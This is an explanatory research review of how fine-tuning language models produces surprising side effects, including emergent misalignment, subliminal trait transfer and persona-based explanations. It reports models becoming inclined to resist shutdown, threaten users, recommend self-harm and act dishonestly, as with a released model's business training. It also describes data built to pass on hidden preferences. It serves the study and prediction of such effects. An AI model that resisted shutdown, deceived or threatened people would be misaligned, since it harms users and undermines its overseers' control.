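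In one control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for it. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which also depended on what the user had requested.

A second control, training on secure code, can also make unsafe answers more common. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each kind of code and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to prompts designed to elicit them. The rate rose from 40.75% to 45.4% after insecure code, and to 47.85% after secure code. This doesn't refute the original finding, because giving in to harmful requests is different from volunteering threats. But without the secure-code control, readers could have blamed the security holes for a rise that harmless code also produced.

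### Old bird names

In a stranger case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds. Each training example asked for a kind of bird, and the answer was one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were the 19th century. For example, it stated that the United States has 38 states.

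The effect is much weaker in open models. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on 600 examples with the old names, each with a user's name in front of the request. At most 10% of the models' answers to general questions sounded as if they came from the 19th century. The researchers also trained models on 5,000 examples with names from the same book that are still in use, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk". The rate was at most 4.9% for these models and no higher for models trained on 5,000 examples with the old names, so the old names alone had little effect on these small models.

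The number 38 is a clue to whether GPT-4.1 lost its knowledge of the present or only its disposition to talk about it. The United States had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, about four decades after Audubon's book. The fine-tuning examples didn't mention states, so the model must have learned the number in pretraining. It used that knowledge to give an answer that suited a 19th-century speaker.

That doesn't prove that the model still knew there are 50 states today. In the small open models, at least 90% of answers showed no sign of the 19th century, which suggests that the training left most of their ordinary knowledge available. For GPT-4.1, a better test would be to have the fine-tuned model complete a recent news article or mark a pupil's geography homework. If it gave the number of states as 50 in those tasks, it would still be able to get the fact right, as the model with the implanted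 law of gravity was.

Marks and colleagues think that training on old bird names makes the model represent the assistant it is playing as someone living in the 19th century, and that the wrong number of states follows from this. On this interpretation, the model's information about the United States need not have changed. Whether anything now *believes* that there are 38 states depends on whether the believer is the character or the model. The simplest description is that training changed what the model is disposed to assert, since nobody has shown that it removed a fact.

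### Traits in unrelated data

The bird names have some connection with the 19th century, but in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the data have no visible connection with the effect. A teacher model that has a trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes data on another subject, for example by continuing lists of numbers. A student model trained on these data acquires the trait, even when the data contain only numbers.

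Wang and colleagues built datasets of this general kind for four preferences, and had people and language models screen out anything that seemed related to the preferences. They then asked Qwen3-14B to name its favourite animal, leader or place. As a control, they trained on normal data.

| Answer | Before training | After normal data | After data meant to carry the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
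| Panda | 13.4% | 13.4% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 9.4% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 0.8% | 3.4% |

The researchers reported small changes as no change, so the control results look cleaner than they were. The control still matters in the New York case, where a comparison with the original model alone suggests that the special data sharply reduced the preference they were meant to strengthen. Normal data reduced it even further, so the special data may have had a slight effect in the intended direction.

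One explanation is that a teacher's preference for pandas may make it slightly more likely to write some answers. No single answer reveals the preference, but small correlations across thousands of examples can add up to a large effect on the student.

Clarke and colleagues note that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. This makes sense if the teacher's trait corresponds to a particular change in those weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers could then move its weights in a similar direction, but training a network with different starting weights on the same numbers might have a different effect.

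### What sort of character would write this?

Marks and colleagues offer a single explanation for emergent misalignment and the bird-name result. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many kinds of character, because predicting a speech or a novel requires modelling who is speaking. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They suggest predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character.

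They give no formula, but the reasoning resembles updating on evidence. Suppose a model's initial odds are 1,000 to 1 for an honest assistant over a malicious one, and the malicious one would be ten times as likely to slip a security hole into any given program. Three programs with security holes multiply the malicious assistant's odds by 10 × 10 × 10, which makes the two equally likely. If the user has asked for insecure code, both might be equally willing to write it, and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1. This would explain why the first control worked.

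Evidence from inside models also supports this account. Marks and colleagues describe a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that becomes more active in misaligned versions of the model and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern makes misaligned answers more common, and weakening it makes them less common. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening one pattern could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting individual patterns in misaligned models brought the rate of misaligned answers almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

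*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) criticises an earlier character-based explanation for lacking interventions of this kind and showing only that misaligned models' activations resemble those of certain characters.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training prompts. They averaged the original model's activations for the training prompts and measured how far its activations for each of 822 new prompts lay from that average. The correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers after fine-tuning averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the best layer for each. This conflicts with a literal reading of the updating argument, in which a few more insecure programs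 would make the malicious character almost certain, and it should then appear in every conversation.

The format of the data also mattered. Bad medical advice produced much less misalignment when Li and colleagues rewrote it as short programs with the same content. Across the datasets they converted between advice and code, changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. They conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, and that invoking an evil persona adds little to the explanation. As further evidence, they report that models prompted to act evil show no such relationship with distance.

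A defender of persona selection could reply that a prompt sets the character for the whole conversation, while training changes it most in situations that resemble the training data. Results from one Olmo model are harder to explain, because a single villainous character shared by all misaligned models can't account for them. The direction in the activations associated with misalignment after training on medical data was almost unrelated to the one after training on insecure code (a similarity of −0.04, where 1 would mean identical). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model made it *more* misaligned.

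Several different characters could produce the same training data, and Marks and colleagues allow that someone who gives wrong medical answers could be malicious or merely sarcastic. This flexibility makes persona selection harder to test, because almost any side effect, once known, fits some character. Persona selection helps to explain why training on insecure code leads a model to make threats rather than spelling mistakes, and distance helps to explain which prompts elicit the threats. Neither obviously explains how training on a list of numbers could make a model fond of pandas, unless one looks at the weights.

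### Researchers and models as forecasters

Until recently, anyone who wanted to test these explanations had only a few dozen known cases. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, published a collection of 6,575. They define a dataset with surprising side effects by three properties:

- Elicitation: a model shows some behaviour more often after training on the data than before. Another model gives each answer a score of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour, and the average has to exceed the 95% confidence interval for the original model.
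- Naturalness: the data read like ordinary fine-tuning data. A model compares pairs of datasets, and the results give each one a rating, as in chess.
- Surprisingness: someone who reads the data would not expect the effect. In the multiple-choice version of this measure, three models each choose the effect from a list, and the score is the share that choose wrongly.

The collection applies a cut-off only to elicitation, so it includes many datasets whose effects are easy to guess. All three models chose wrongly for 20% of the datasets in the collection.

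The collection covers eight behaviours: recommending self-harm, condoning drunk driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, speaking as if in the 19th century, acting distressed, preferring academia, and siding with the Trisolarans, who are aliens in a science fiction novel. One dataset for distress consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress. A model trained on it responds to criticism by apologising over and over.

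To test how well people can foresee such effects, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and excluded four who failed an attention check. The remaining 21 made 168 predictions about 64 of the datasets. For each prediction, they saw ten examples from the dataset, could open all 150 or so, and chose one of the eight behaviours. Many datasets caused more than one of these behaviours, so the main score counts any of them as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, took the same test.

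| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight behaviours that the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour that the dataset was meant to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The first row overstates how well both the researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol could predict effects from the data. About 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer without reading the data would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers did. Ye and colleagues think the effect is so common because the original model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with those questions. When GPT-5.6 Sol did not choose the intended behaviour, it usually chose resisting shutdown. The second row is therefore better evidence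 of what a reader can learn from the particular data, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the researchers is larger there.

Carelessness alone does not explain the researchers' errors, because their accuracy rose with their stated confidence and was much higher on the least surprising datasets (24 points above chance) than on the most surprising (5 points). But they spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each prediction, which is too short for a thorough audit. Ye and colleagues were also looking for data that readers would misjudge, so people may do better with ordinary training data.

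Most of these side effects also appear in other models. Ye and colleagues found them in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, then trained five other Qwen and Llama models on each dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour became more common in all five. The share was 84% for datasets whose effects the three models had guessed, but only 53% for those that all three had missed. Effects that are harder to foresee from the text therefore seem to depend more on the particular model.

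### A side effect in a released model

Ye and colleagues' datasets are small and synthetic, and many of the effects are modest. Anthropic reports a case from its own products in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. It had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in dealing with hostile AI agents. Anthropic later discovered that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

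Anthropic doesn't say how much more often the model was dishonest as a result, and the two models may differ in other ways, so the size of the effect is unknown. Removing the training seems to have made the model do worse in a simulation where it runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Opus 4.7 finished with $7,971 and $10,937 at two effort settings, while Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 and $2,992, respectively. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

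People who are good at hard bargaining often bluff, and persona selection would predict that training an assistant to bargain makes it more like them. But this explanation came after the discovery. A developer who had asked beforehand what sort of character does well in business could just as easily have answered "a diligent one" as "one who bluffs".

### Forecasts from inside the model

If readers often miss a side effect, measurements of the model that is about to be trained may do better. The method in Wang and colleagues' paper, from February 2026, imitates training without changing any weights. They run the original model on the training examples and average its activations into a list of numbers h. Then they ask it test questions and add a multiple of h to its activations a as it answers:

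a′ = a + αh.

If the altered model names pandas more often, the researchers predict that training on the data will have the same effect. For pandas, the method took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 seconds for training the model.

The panda forecast was good. The rate of "panda" answers was 13.4% before training, the method predicted 25.8%, and the actual rate afterwards was 30.0%. For Ronald Reagan, it predicted 22.0% and the actual rate was 98.4%. For New York City, it predicted a rise to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. The researchers tried a range of values for α and reported the best one, which someone making a real forecast wouldn't know, so even the panda result needs some caution. Large values of α turned the output into nonsense, which may be why the method couldn't reproduce an effect as strong as Reagan's.

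*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026) tries to predict how training a model on one value affects others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, trained models on one value at a time, and measured how far each model's choices then followed the rest. If a model's score for a value rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the effect is 0.5, because training has closed half of the gap to 1. If the score falls by half, from 0.6 to 0.3, the effect is −0.5.

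They then checked whether two values that look similar before training also affect each other more. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the original model's activations, recorded on examples of each value in practice, had a correlation of 0.45. No similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects of training are not. The activations therefore contain information about side effects that the descriptions lack, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

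In November, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, reported a more regular pattern. They trained models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often the models did the same on others, such as home repairs. Across five models and many training settings, the two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other topic) = A + B × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic),

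where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 84% at 1. Suppose A is −0.5 and B is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions should then do so for 50% of questions about home repairs, and one at 50% on medicine should be at about 31% on repairs.

A line fitted to four of the models could predict the results for the fifth. It typically accounted for 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% in flattery, though some models departed from it. This method is more accurate than the other two, but its task is easier because the forecaster must already have trained the model and measured its behaviour on the training topic. It predicts how far a known behaviour will spread, so it would not have linked training on old bird names to answers about the number of states.

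### Unforeseen and unforeseeable effects

All three methods also need someone to name the behaviour in advance. Ye and colleagues tested a way to avoid this by showing Claude Opus 4.8 each dataset and asking it to list four possible side effects, without giving it options to choose from. At least one guess came close to the intended behaviour for all but 19% of the datasets.

Whether a dataset's effect is surprising therefore depends on the reader as well as the data. The researchers in the study missed the intended effect about four times in five, but GPT-5.6 Sol identified it more than half the time from the same examples, so many of the effects they missed were foreseeable. Even when no reader foresees an effect, a developer can train a small model on the data and check how its behaviour changes. Of the datasets that changed the behaviour of Ye and colleagues' small model, 82% had the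 same effect on a model eight times its size.

Showing that an effect can't be predicted would take different evidence. Some of the datasets did not reproduce their effect when Ye and colleagues trained the same model on them again. The best forecast for a single run on such a dataset is a probability, which a developer can estimate by repeating the training.

In subliminal learning, readers can't predict the effect because they lack information, not because it depends on chance. The same list of numbers can pass on a preference to a student model that shares the teacher's starting weights and have no effect on one that doesn't. A reader who has only the list can't tell which will happen, but might be able to if they also had the student's weights and knew which model wrote the list.
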